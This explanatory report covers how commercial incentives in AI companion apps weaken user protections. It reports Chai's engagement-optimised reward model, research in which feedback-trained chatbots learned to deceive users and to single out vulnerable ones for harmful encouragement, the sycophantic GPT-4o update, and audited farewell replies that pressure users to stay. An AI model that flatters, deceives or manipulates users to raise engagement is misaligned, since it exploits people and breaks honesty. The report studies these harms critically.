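# Commercial incentives and user protection in AI companion apps

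## What are companion apps, and what protects their users?

A companion app has a chatbot that keeps a lasting persona and relationship with the user, as friend, partner or confidant. Replika, Character.AI, Nomi, Talkie and Chai are among the better known. New Replika users answer a long questionnaire about their wishes and mental health, then design one companion, an animated figure in a room they can decorate. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through five companion apps screen by screen. They noted that Replika's "diary" and memory features make it seem that the character carries on while the app is closed. HiWaifu, another of the five, is closer to a marketplace, where users browse anime characters and choose one to roleplay with.

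Companion apps use the same underlying technology as other chatbots. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT) with three layers around it: a definition of the persona, a store of facts from earlier conversations, and a set of human-like cues. At Character.AI, the cues included typing indicators, an "um" or "uh" in the speech, and pauses that imitate someone composing a reply. These cues make users more likely to think a person wrote the text, but don't improve the answers.

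Replika is one of the oldest large companion apps. Eugenia Kuyda, co-founder of the software company Luka, lost a friend in 2015 and turned the friend's text messages into a chatbot. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), Luka had mainly offered restaurant recommendations before it released Replika to the public in 2017, reportedly as a "digital monument" to the friend.

The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists relief from loneliness and depression among the possible benefits of companion apps. It also lists emotional dependence, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm as risks, and calls the risks underexplored. Sara Megan Kay, who found Replika in 2021 and calls her companion her husband, told Axios in *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), "We're lonely, not stupid," and said that most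 people who choose AI for company know what they are getting into.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Some people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for companionship. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* reports that many users mourned the older model, 4o, when OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 in August 2025, and that the company brought 4o back for a time. Such use blurs the line between companion apps and general assistants, which researchers and legislators have drawn in different places.

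The widest definition is based on how people use a system. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended. By this definition, ChatGPT is a companion for someone who mourned the loss of GPT-4o, even if a colleague uses it only as a tool.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines its scope by capability. It covers any system with human-like, adaptive responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, along with some video-game characters and voice speakers. The word "only" makes it hard to exempt a general assistant that will also discuss a user's divorce.

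New York's definition is narrower and is based on design. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems that their makers primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

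Purpose is the most useful way to define companion apps when studying commercial incentives. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it, because the two overlap in use and increasingly run on the same software. A company that sells a relationship has chosen to earn money from attachment, whereas the attachment to 4o developed in a product that people mostly buy for other things. Character.AI is a borderline case, since it presents itself as entertainment and offers millions of user-made characters. It still counts as a companion app because the characters persist and people come back to them.

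### Who controls what

The operator is the company that runs the app and sets its rules, prices and safeguards. The model developer is the company that trains the AI model behind the app. One company can be both. xAI, for example, trains the Grok models and in July 2025 released companion characters inside its own Grok app, according to *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025). Different companies can also fill the two roles. Luka, for example, once ran Replika partly on GPT-3, which OpenAI trained. The developer can then alter or withdraw the model, and the operator has to pass the change on to users who may never have heard of the developer.

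Users control less than the long menus of hair colours and personality traits suggest. They can shape the persona, decide whether to pay, and leave, but they cannot choose the model, set the operator's filters or keep the service running. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) presents the views of people who also thought that platforms held substantial control over access, continuity, safety systems and recourse, and that users often had to deal with the emotional and practical consequences alone.

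Apple and Google decide which companion apps to list in their stores and show an age rating for each, but the rating is based on answers the app's operator supplies. Rijo reports a count by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io in which 2,589 of 4,346 companion apps, or 60%, had a rating that allowed minors. Of 306 apps listed in both stores, 106 were rated 17+ on Apple's App Store but open to minors on Google Play. The stores may soon matter more, because a separate California law requires them to send app developers a signal of the user's age. *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), a note by the law firm ZwillGen, predicts that this signal will become one of the main ways to tell when child protections apply.

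The state can require a protection, penalise an operator that drops it, or order a service to stop, and its courts can decide who operates the service. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of the app, its models, and its adult users' accounts and chats. A Delaware court will hear the matter on December 7 and 8, and if the judge approves the sale, millions of people will have a new operator they did not choose.

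### The protections

A user protection is any rule or feature that guards the user's interests. Six kinds matter most, and control over them is uneven.

| Protection | Who can switch it on | Who can switch it off or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Operator; app store, by passing on an age signal; state | Operator, where no law demands a check; a minor who gives a false age |
| Limits on sexual or self-harm content | Model developer, in training; operator, with filters; state | Operator, by relaxing filters or changing models; model developer, by retraining |
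| Crisis responses, such as a referral to a suicide hotline | Operator; state | Operator, where no law demands them |
| Honesty about being an AI | Operator; state | Operator, by scripting a persona that claims to be human, where the law allows it |
| Privacy | Operator, through its policy and security; state, including courts | Operator, by rewriting the policy; a later owner, with users' consent |
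| Freedom to leave | Operator, with easy cancellation, deletion and data export; state | Operator, by making the exit slow, costly or painful |

The operator can weaken all six protections as far as the law allows. A user can refuse to share a secret or close the account, but cannot turn most of the other protections on or off.

A platform's written promises are a poor guide to whether its protections work. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared the policies of six romantic AI platforms, some Chinese and some English-language. All six claimed to protect minors, but the English-language platforms offered only minimal safeguards, which stated rules with little means of enforcing them. Character.AI has gone further. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported in October 2025 that the company would bar under-18s from conversations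 with its chatbots. The investment research firm Sacra adds that the company planned to verify ages with biometric scans or government ID.

Age checks that strong reduce users' privacy, which is another row in the table. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* supported age limits but objected to OpenAI's plan to use an outside vendor, because tying names and birth dates to accounts was "unnecessary and violative of privacy". Another, who worked with teenagers, expected them to "find a way" around any check.

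A privacy protection can exist only in a chatbot's replies. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a court filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. When users asked Character.AI's chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission, but no one at the company had undertaken to honour that answer. The company's policy allowed it to transfer personal information if its ownership changed, and it had updated that policy on July 1, while it was looking for a buyer.

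Users need more than a delete button to be free to leave a companion app. Character.AI has a delete button, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the operator's bankruptcy notice, reminded users that they could also export their data. But the export contains only a record of the conversations. The operator keeps the model and software that produced the companion's replies, so a user who moves to a rival has to rebuild the companion from a transcript. Some designs also hinder users from leaving while they are still in the app. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) argues that such designs require changes to the platform's structure, because policing individual moments of deception would miss them.

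### How many people use them

No reliable count of users exists, and the published figures measure different things. The best recent figures for Character.AI come from the US Trustee's filing, which Smalley reports as 12 million monthly active users worldwide and an average of two hours a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives older, widely repeated figures of 20 million monthly users and 80 minutes a day, the latter from the company's chief executive. The ban on minors came between the two and may explain part of the fall in users. Yet Rijo gives over 20 million for May 2026, half a year after the ban, so either the number fell steeply over the summer or people were still repeating an old figure. The filing deserves more weight than a chief executive's remark, though it probably also relies on the company's own data.

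Accounts are a third measure. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) mentions roughly 21 million accounts in the United States alone, over 2 million of them belonging to minors. That is far more than the app's monthly users in the whole world, because an account remains after its owner has stopped opening the app. (Under the terms of the sale, the minors' accounts do not go to the buyer.)

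Estimates vary even more for Replika. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) cites 30.7 million downloads and about 542,000 monthly active users, or fewer than one active user for every fifty downloads. Sacra estimates about 2 million monthly users, nearly four times as many. Both figures appear to be outside estimates, and neither source explains its method well enough to show which is more accurate.

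Most of the usage data for the smaller apps is web traffic. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, found 6.4 million visits for Character.AI and 6.2 million for PolyBuzz, against 706,000 for Talkie, 221,000 for Chai, 81,000 for Replika and 48,000 for Nomi. These counts leave out people who use the phone apps, so they are a better guide to the apps' ranking than to their relative sizes.

Estimates of the market's size depend on what counts as a companion app. The analytics firm Appfigures found 337 active, revenue-earning companion apps in mid-2025, with about 220 million downloads between them. A year later, Deepsee.io's list had nearly thirteen times as many entries. The operator of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion that Microsoft launched in 2014, claims about 660 million users, but Rijo notes that it has never had this number audited. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of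 1,060 American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly, but these results depend on what the teenagers took "companion" to mean. The figures support only the modest conclusion that the largest apps have millions of monthly users, many of them young.

### Two risks that pull against each other

These users face two risks from the company that runs the app. The company may loosen a protection to make more money from longer use and paid intimacy. It may also change, restrict or close a companion abruptly enough to hurt the people attached to it.

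Reducing the first risk can cause the second, because several of the protections affect the user's relationship with the companion. Content limits change what the companion will say, and age checks determine who can keep talking to it. A new filter can feel like a partner turning cold overnight to someone who has spent a year in a romantic relationship with a companion. Luka set off a crisis of this kind among Replika users in February 2023 when it restricted erotic roleplay, meaning sexual text conversation with the chatbot. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* wanted operators to step in over suicide or paedophilia, but opposed guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

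The two risks can also occur separately. A hotline referral or a stricter privacy policy leaves the persona almost untouched. The loss of 4o upset people although OpenAI had presented the change as an upgrade, so abrupt change can hurt users even when it isn't a protective measure. Users cannot always tell which kind of change they face. Another participant in the same study suspected that operators who retire a model may cite safety when their motive is cost.

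A limit introduced three years after launch takes away something users have built part of their lives around, and perhaps paid for, which the same limit at launch would not. An operator that starts with loose rules therefore makes it more harmful to tighten them later, and the longer it waits, the more people it will hurt. It can still reduce the harm by tightening them gradually. Character.AI, for example, first limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day, then tapered their access until the full ban on November 25, 2025, about four weeks after the announcement.

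## Why does a companion app gain from weaker protections?

Most companion apps let people talk for free and charge for extra features. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the price of a Replika subscription as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, make voice calls, meet it in virtual reality, and engage in erotic roleplay. According to Mozilla's privacy review, *Replika* (2024), buying the status of romantic partner also unlocked new topics of conversation. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, so romance was a good part of what Replika's maker, Luka, had to sell.

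At least some of these prices have since come down. On March 30, 2026, the price tracker App Pricing Lab recorded monthly plans at $7.99 and $14.99, annual plans at $49.99 and $69.99, and packs of "gems", the app's currency, at $0.99 to $19.99. More expensive tiers have also appeared. In Canada, the App Store's *Replika* page lists annual plans called Ultra and Platinum at 114.99 and 123.99 Canadian dollars. On Replika's help pages, Luka promises Ultra buyers "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection". They can also save memories and see which ones the companion uses. Memory is much of what makes a companion feel like the same one from week to week, so Luka is charging extra for part of the user's bond with it.

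Charging for intimacy works differently once users are attached to a companion, because no rival sells the same one. OpenAI's staff saw this in 2020, when Replika ran partly on its model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that signs of troubling dependence emerged when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

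Advertising earns an app money for the time users spend in it, even if they don't subscribe. Character.AI sold a $9.99 monthly plan with faster replies and voice calls, and Sacra reports that it also ran ads from brands such as Yelp and Webtoon in its social feed. Sacra estimated Character.AI's revenue at $30 million a year in July 2025. If all of that came from full-price subscriptions, about 250,000 people were paying, or roughly one in eighty of the 20 million monthly users the company had reported the year before. A small minority of users therefore seems to have paid for the rest, though this calculation is rough and the revenue and user figures come from different years.

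Conversations are worth something too, mainly as training material that users supply for nothing. A strict privacy rule would cut that supply.

More talk does not always mean more profit, because the operator pays for computing on every reply, while a subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages or a thousand. The operator most needs subscribers to renew. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.ai partly blamed legal costs for its bankruptcy but told the court that its business was unsustainable even without them.

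### What a lost subscriber costs

Churn is the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. If an app charges *p* a month and a constant share *c* of its subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber pays this much before leaving:

*p* + *p*(1 − *c*) + *p*(1 − *c*)² + … = *p* ÷ *c*

A hypothetical app that charges $20 a month and loses 20% of its subscribers each month earns an average of $100 from each subscriber. If one feature keeps the monthly loss to 15%, that average rises to $133. Removing the feature would then cost the operator $33 per subscriber, a quarter of its revenue, whether the feature is an excellent memory or a companion that begs users not to cancel.

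If this app has 100,000 subscribers, the feature is worth about $3.3 million over the time they stay. An operator that cared only about profit would keep the feature, even if it harmed users, unless it expected removal to save more than that in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A one-point cut in churn is also worth more when users are more attached and fewer of them leave. It adds about $5 per subscriber when churn falls from 20% to 19%, and $67 when churn falls from 6% to 5%.

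The formula assumes constant churn, but real churn changes over time. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) modelled return visits to the companion app Chai with a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens, so people who get through the early weeks tend to stay. The formula also leaves out computing costs and the lower value of money received later, but none of these simplifications changes the direction of the incentive.

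Replika's 2024 pricing is consistent with many monthly subscribers leaving early. A year's subscription cost about as much as three and a half monthly payments, a generous discount unless many monthly subscribers would have left within a few months anyway. Luka, Replika's operator, may also have wanted the money sooner. The lifetime plan is an exception to the incentive to retain users. It cost as much as fifteen monthly payments, and after buying it, a user brought in no more revenue except through gems and other extras, but still used computing time that Luka had to pay for.

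### How Chai trained for engagement

Engagement is how much people use an app, and retention is the share who keep using it. Few companies publish how they raise either. Chai Research, whose app has chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, did so in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The models in the paper are now far out of date, but the method is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

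Chai started from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. The researchers then needed to find out which replies users found engaging. Paying people to judge them would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers labeled the replies based on what users did. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of what happened next.

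One label depended on whether the user kept talking. In a conversation with *L* replies, reply number *i* received the label

*yᵢ* = 1 if *i* ≤ *L* − *K*, and *yᵢ* = 0 otherwise.

A reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it. (The paper's printed formula puts one reply in both groups, so this follows the paper's definition in words.) With *K* = 1, only the last reply in a conversation counts as a failure. *K* = 2, which counts the last two replies as failures, worked better.

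Another label came from the button that lets users ask for a different reply:

*yᵢ* = 1 if the user did not ask for another version of reply *i*, and *yᵢ* = 0 if they did.

A combined label required both: the user kept talking and did not ask for another version.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a second and smaller model that scores replies. It read the recent conversation and a candidate reply *r*, and estimated the chance that the reply would earn a 1:

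*R*(*r*) = *P*(*y* = 1 | *r*, the conversation so far)

Chai's smallest version had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size. The chatbot itself needed no retraining. For each turn it drafted *N* replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score:

chosen reply = the *r* among *r*¹, …, *rᴺ* with the largest *R*(*r*)

Chai settled on drafting four replies (*N* = 4). Drafting 16 lengthened conversations by almost another 14%, but it took four times as much computing and risked making users wait. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

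Chai checked whether this worked with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare what they do. A quick test measured the average length of conversations over about twelve hours. Versions that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. The table shows the changes in one such experiment, relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

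| What the reward model learned to predict | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative increases, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. If 10 users in 100 would otherwise have come back on day 30, 13 would have come back with the combined label. Conversations were up to 70% longer according to the paper's abstract, but the largest increase in its detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

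The training label that lengthened conversations most also improved retention least. Predicting whether users would reject a reply and ask for another hardly lengthened conversations, yet it doubled the gain in retention. This counts against the simplest explanation, that an operator profits by keeping people typing. Asking for another reply is a small complaint, and a chatbot that draws fewer complaints may simply be better. Training on users' explicit opinions lengthened conversations less than training on their behaviour did. Reward models trained on star ratings lengthened them by under 10%, but most ratings were already the maximum of four stars, which left little to learn from.

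The measure of conversation length that Chai was trying to raise also excluded the app's most absorbed users. On October 25, 2022, the app hosted 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations can distort an average, so the researchers reasonably left out every conversation of more than 100 messages.

Limiting free messages earns the app money from users who want to keep talking. In the same data, users who didn't pay could send 70 messages a day, and so many used all 70 in one conversation that the chart of conversation lengths has a spike at 70.

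In *Strategic Round II*, a timeline of its own history, Chai Research credits its reward model with a "huge boost" in day-30 retention. Lu and colleagues, also at Chai, acknowledged in 2024 that retention might not match what really matters in a chatbot, and they added a second measure, the average time each visiting user spent in the app. They found that a random mix of three small models beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both measures. Chai's reward model chose the small models' replies but apparently not GPT-3.5's, so the result may owe as much to tuning for engagement as to the mixing. For a small company, such tuning is cheaper than building a more capable model. In a 2025 press release carried by PRUnderground, Chai reported revenue of $48 million a year and praised new features that had "deepened user engagement and retention".

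### Why a good goodbye scores badly

Irvine and colleagues did not report any test of how their system handled farewells or crises. What follows is an inference from their formulas.

Suppose a user writes at one in the morning that they have to sleep. The chatbot drafts four replies. Three wish the user good night, and the fourth hints at a secret. After a plain "good night", most users send one more message or none, so with *K* = 2 that reply usually gets a 0. After the hint, some users ask what the secret is and stay for a while, and in those cases the reply gets a 1. Over millions of examples, the reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that keep users talking after they have said they are leaving. The app then shows the hint, even though nobody at the company has written a rule about farewells.

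Several protections can count as failures when a chatbot's replies are labeled by whether the user leaves or asks for another reply. If a chatbot refers a suicidal user to a hotline and the user closes the app to call, the referral counts as a failure. Refusing to continue a sexual scene may lead the user to ask for another reply, which also counts as a failure. A reminder that the companion is software may prompt both reactions.

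The published results don't show how strong this effect was at Chai. Farewells are a small share of all replies, and the app could pick one that pressed the user to stay only if the chatbot had drafted it. The 30-day test might also have favoured a gentler system, if people who can leave easily are more willing to come back. But the reward model's labels recorded nothing about what users did the next day. Researchers have since found manipulative farewells in several companion apps, which is consistent with the inference but doesn't prove that labels like these were the cause.

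### Learning which users to manipulate

Chai's reward model only chose among replies that the chatbot had already drafted. An operator can go further and train the chatbot itself on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

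The experiment covered four settings, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all of them. When users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and approved of replies that supported it, the chatbot encouraged drug use. When a ticket-booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the chatbot said the booking had gone through. It also left out the dangers when advising on a risky choice, and in conversations about political opinions it agreed with extreme views.

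The researchers repeated the drug-and-violence setting with a mixed population, since it is unlikely that every user would reward bad advice. Most simulated users were independent and rewarded sensible replies, while a minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details, and it urged them on while giving everyone else sound advice. It still did this when the details did not describe them as gullible.

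Common remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead, which is harder to catch than lying. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

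The experiment's obvious weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers decided when simulated users would reward harm, and they concede that the risky-choices setting was unrealistic. The study still shows that if even a few users reward harmful replies, this kind of training can lead a model to find those users. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

Companion apps plausibly meet that condition. Some of their users are lonely or in distress, and many of the apps store facts about each user, which would supply the cues that the chatbot in the experiment relied on. An ordinary A/B test would probably miss the problem, because a version that harmed 2% of users and suited the rest could still score better on average.

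### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder form of this with real users of ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

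OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked good by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

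Before release, the update passed OpenAI's automated evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impression, and launched the update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* and reported details missing from the company's own account. OpenAI had A/B tested several versions. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and returned to it most reliably each day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too prone to prolong conversations and validate users.

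The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague, and the employees, who most likely spoke anonymously, may have had reasons to make it sound clearer than it was. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to the doubts of people who had used the model.

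Users complained at once. One asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the model said it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small changes that it would previously have made without announcement.

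OpenAI kept user ratings as a source of training signals. Ryan Lowe, a former employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky", because no one understands all the ways it can go wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman described even the March version, restored by the rollback, as too flattering. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than the one before it.

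### Nobody has to want the harm

Neither company appears to have intended to hurt anyone. Chai's researchers assumed that people talk longer to chatbots they enjoy, which is often true. OpenAI's managers had a version that users preferred. At both companies, a team chose a metric, tested changes against it and kept the ones that improved it. After enough rounds, a product built this way contains whatever raised the metric, including things no one would have proposed.

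Most protections either lower the metric a company tracks or leave it unchanged. An age check turns away new users, a content limit annoys subscribers, and an easy exit lets them leave. The benefits to users usually aren't measured. Chai, for example, reported conversation length, rejected replies, star ratings and retention, but nothing about users' sleep, spending or distress.

Rare harms would be hard to detect even if an operator looked for them. Suppose, as another invented example, that a crisis response prevents one serious injury per 20,000 users each month. In a month-long test with 10,000 users per group, the operator should expect an average of half an injury in the group without the protection and none in the group with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The same test could detect a 12% change in retention, so the operator would see a drop of that size caused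 by the protection but not the injuries it prevented.

Operators have a reasonable defence of these measures. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *New York Times* that the company watches whether users return because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But people return to things they wish they used less as well as to things that help them, and a count of daily visits cannot show which is happening.

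An operator can decide to keep a protection regardless of metrics, as OpenAI tried to do when it made behaviour a reason to block a launch. But managers then have to defend that decision every time growth slows, because revenue depends on growth. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a cycle in which better models bring wider use and "adoption drives revenue". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, two months after the less flattering GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year.

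## What manipulative features have researchers found in the apps?

A dark pattern is a design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make. Shopping sites and mobile games have long used dark patterns in their buttons, prices and menus. Companion apps do too, but they can also pressure users through the companion's own messages. Researchers have most closely studied the messages sent when a user tries to leave.

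### Replies to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in over half of the longest ones. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas explained that the app can detect from a farewell that the user is about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to use that moment to delay them.

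The team then audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, starting afresh each time. Two of the researchers then classified the 1,200 replies using six manipulative tactics they had drawn up from the same replies.

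PolyBuzz's companions used at least one tactic in 59% of their replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish's used none. The widely quoted rate of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and it falls to 31% if Flourish is included. GPT-4o had no earlier conversations with any of the companions, so these rates describe the first few minutes of use. Rates after a year of use could be higher or lower.

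Chai's low rate is weak evidence against the idea that training chatbots for engagement makes them press users who say goodbye to stay. Chai used such training, yet its chatbots pressed users to stay far less often than PolyBuzz's or Talkie's. The evidence is weak because Chai may have changed its methods after publishing them in 2023, and little is known about how the other companies train their chatbots.

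To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran experiments on American adults, registering their analysis plans in advance. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics, in words taken from the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single farewell and reply from an imaginary app. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using it and to criticise it to others.

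| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of something to come ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
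| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer, and the hint worked best. The finding that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14-fold" refers to messages sent after the hint, measured against a very low baseline. Participants sent an average of about 0.25 messages after a plain goodbye, compared with three to four after the hint, which also kept them about 80 seconds longer.

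The comparison probably overstates the tactics' effect, because the plain goodbye ended the conversation while the hint raised a question. A friendly "What are you doing tonight?" might also have kept people typing. The experiment didn't test such a reply, so it can't show how much of the delay came from manipulation rather than from simply inviting an answer.

Participants also reported how they had felt, and curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who told the companion, "You take care of yourself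 too." Another asked, "Are you threatening me?" after the companion grabbed them by the arm.

Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a plain goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both, so it works with hardly any prior relationship. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment of the chat about the same.

The last two columns of the table are the most useful to an operator. Neediness kept people only briefly and made many want to quit, while the hint kept them longest with no measurable downside for the operator. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. Participants did find the hint more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but this didn't make them more inclined to quit or complain. Suspicion may still offer some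 protection, since people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity, according to a webinar summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026). All of these findings rest on what participants said about an app they had never used and didn't subscribe to.

### Prices, levels and erotic content

Rauh and colleagues examined the rest of the app, from sign-up to cancellation. They listed over 130 companion apps, kept those that focus on simulating a relationship with a customisable character, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Only Replika was also in the Harvard audit.

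In November 2025, one researcher followed a script in each app on a factory-reset phone. The script covered signing up, trying the free features, buying virtual currency, and buying and then cancelling a subscription. The whole team annotated the sign-up recordings. Two people independently annotated the rest for each app and then compared notes. The team defined a dark pattern as any interface that manipulates the user's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. The first column of figures below combines three of the study's categories.

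| App | Dark patterns | Human-like design | Stereotypes and erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 33 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 3 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 13 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 4 |

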